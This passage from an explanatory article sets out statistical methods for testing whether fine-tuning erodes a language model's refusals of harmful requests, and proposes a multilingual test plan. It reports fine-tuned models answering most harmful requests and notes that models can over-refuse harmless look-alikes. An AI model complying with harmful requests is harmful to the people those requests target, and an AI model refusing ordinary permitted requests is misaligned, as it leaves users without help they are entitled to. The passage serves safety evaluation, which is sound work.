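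But a regression test uses the same requests both times, and comparing the replies request by request usually gives a clearer answer. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, developed this approach at Amazon for checking whether compressed models give fewer correct answers. Applied to refusals, let b be the number of requests that the model refused before fine-tuning and answers afterwards, and c the number that it answered before and now refuses. Requests with the same outcome both times don't affect the comparison. The rise in standard errors is approximately:

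z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

In each row of this invented example, the model answers 44 of the 440 requests before fine-tuning and 66 afterwards.

| Pattern | Newly answered, b | Newly refused, c | Rise (points) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies before and after are unrelated | 59 | 37 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Most replies stay the same | 30 | 8 | 5 | 3.6 |
| Refusals are only lost | 22 | 0 | 5 | 4.7 |

Pairing doesn't help when the two replies to a request are unrelated. It helps when most requests get the same outcome both times, because fewer random changes then obscure the rise. The exact version of the test treats each request whose outcome changed as a coin toss. If fine-tuning had no overall effect, the chance of at least 30 heads in 38 tosses would be about 0.02%.

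Some outcomes change even without fine-tuning. When Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B twice in the same way on tests of knowledge and reasoning, 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong. When they compressed the model's weights to 4 bits, 12.6% switched. A developer who compresses the fine-tuned model for release should therefore compress the original that way too before comparing the two.

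Some of the Amazon team's advice doesn't suit refusal tests. To save money, they suggest removing questions whose outcome rarely changes when the original model answers them several times. In a refusal test, that would remove the requests the original model refuses most reliably, and fine-tuning can make a model answer those too. Guo and colleagues' fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B answered about three quarters of the harmful requests, and the original model had probably refused most of those consistently.

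A rise that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that refusals are intact, either. Suppose a fine-tuned model newly answers seven of 100 requests and newly refuses two. The measured rise is 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 11, so the true change could be zero or more than 10 points. If a developer passes every model whose rise isn't significant, smaller tests are easier to pass. A safer rule is to set a tolerance, such as 10 points, and pass the model only if the whole interval lies below it. The 440-request example with 30 new answers and 8 new refusals would pass, since its interval runs from about 2 to 8 points.

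### Thirty comparisons and 1.5 false alarms

The more languages and conversation lengths a developer tests, the more likely it is that refusals will appear to have eroded in at least one of them by chance. Ten languages at three conversation lengths make 30 comparisons. If fine-tuning had no effect and the developer tested each comparison at the 5% level, there would be 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 false alarms on average. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Results from translations of the same requests aren't independent, which changes that probability but not the average.

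The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to 0.17% for each one. The paired example with 30 new answers and 8 new refusals is still well below this threshold, at 0.02%, but the same 5-point rise measured on separate sets of requests is above it, at about 1.2%.

Kübler and colleagues offer two other methods. One adds up b and c across all the comparisons, which works well when a loss is spread evenly. It could miss a case like Gemma-3-4B, where compliance fell in English and rose in Portuguese, because the changes partly cancel. The other takes the comparison with the largest loss, measured in standard errors, and simulates how large the largest loss would be by chance, so it is better at finding a loss concentrated in one language.

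A developer can also repeat any comparison that raises an alarm, using a new set of requests. With 30 comparisons and a 5% false alarm rate, an average of only 30 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.075 comparisons would raise a false alarm both times.

### A test plan and its cost

The following plan is an inference from the evidence above, but none of these studies tested it. It assumes that a developer saves ten checkpoints during fine-tuning, tests all of them in English, and chooses one as a release candidate for wider testing.

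| Test | Models | Model replies |
|---|---|---|
| English: 440 harmful requests, 250 harmless look-alikes, 50 ordinary questions | Original and 10 checkpoints | 11 × 740 = 8,140 |
| The 440 English harmful requests again | Original | 440 |
| The same 740 prompts in the fine-tuning language and three others | Original and candidate | 2 × 4 × 740 = 5,920 |
| 300 fixed three-turn conversations, in English and the fine-tuning language | Original and candidate | 2 × 2 × 900 = 3,600 |
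| The final request of each conversation, sent alone | Original and candidate | 2 × 2 × 300 = 1,200 |
| Total | | 19,300 |

This total is a little over a quarter of the 70,080 replies that Larsen generated. It includes 6,540 replies from the original model, which the developer can reuse for later fine-tuned versions as long as the test stays the same. If the fine-tuning data is in English, the developer can use another language in place of the fine-tuning language.

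The three other languages should be ones many users write in. In at least one of them, the original model should refuse many harmful requests but not nearly all, because refusals there may be easiest to lose.

The harmless look-alikes are needed to detect over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything would satisfy every safety measure in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026). The 50 ordinary questions test whether the model can still write a usable answer in each language. Running the English harmful requests twice on the original model shows how many labels change when the model and requests stay the same.

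The plan makes seven main comparisons for the release candidate, covering single requests in five languages and conversations in two. Each comparison should therefore use a significance threshold of about 0.7% instead of 5%. If 10% of the outcomes change between the two runs, a test with 440 requests would detect a true rise of 5 percentage points about four times out of five. The 300 conversations could detect a rise of about 6 points equally often.

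The judge should use at least four labels: refusal, safe answer, harmful answer and unusable reply. Where possible, it should label replies in their original language, since back-translation adds errors to individual labels. Someone who speaks the language should then read every pair of replies whose label changed, which would be about 44 pairs per language if 10% change. That person should also read about 50 pairs with unchanged labels, because if the judge labels a harmful answer after fine-tuning as a refusal, the lost refusal won't appear among the changed pairs.

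Developers who serve many languages can screen the rest with 100 harmful requests in each. This would catch the largest losses, but it wouldn't reliably detect a 5-point rise. For example, Gemma-3-1B's 25-point rise in Portuguese after mild training would have been about four standard errors with 100 requests, even without pairing. Ten more languages would add 2,000 replies, half from the original model and half from the candidate.
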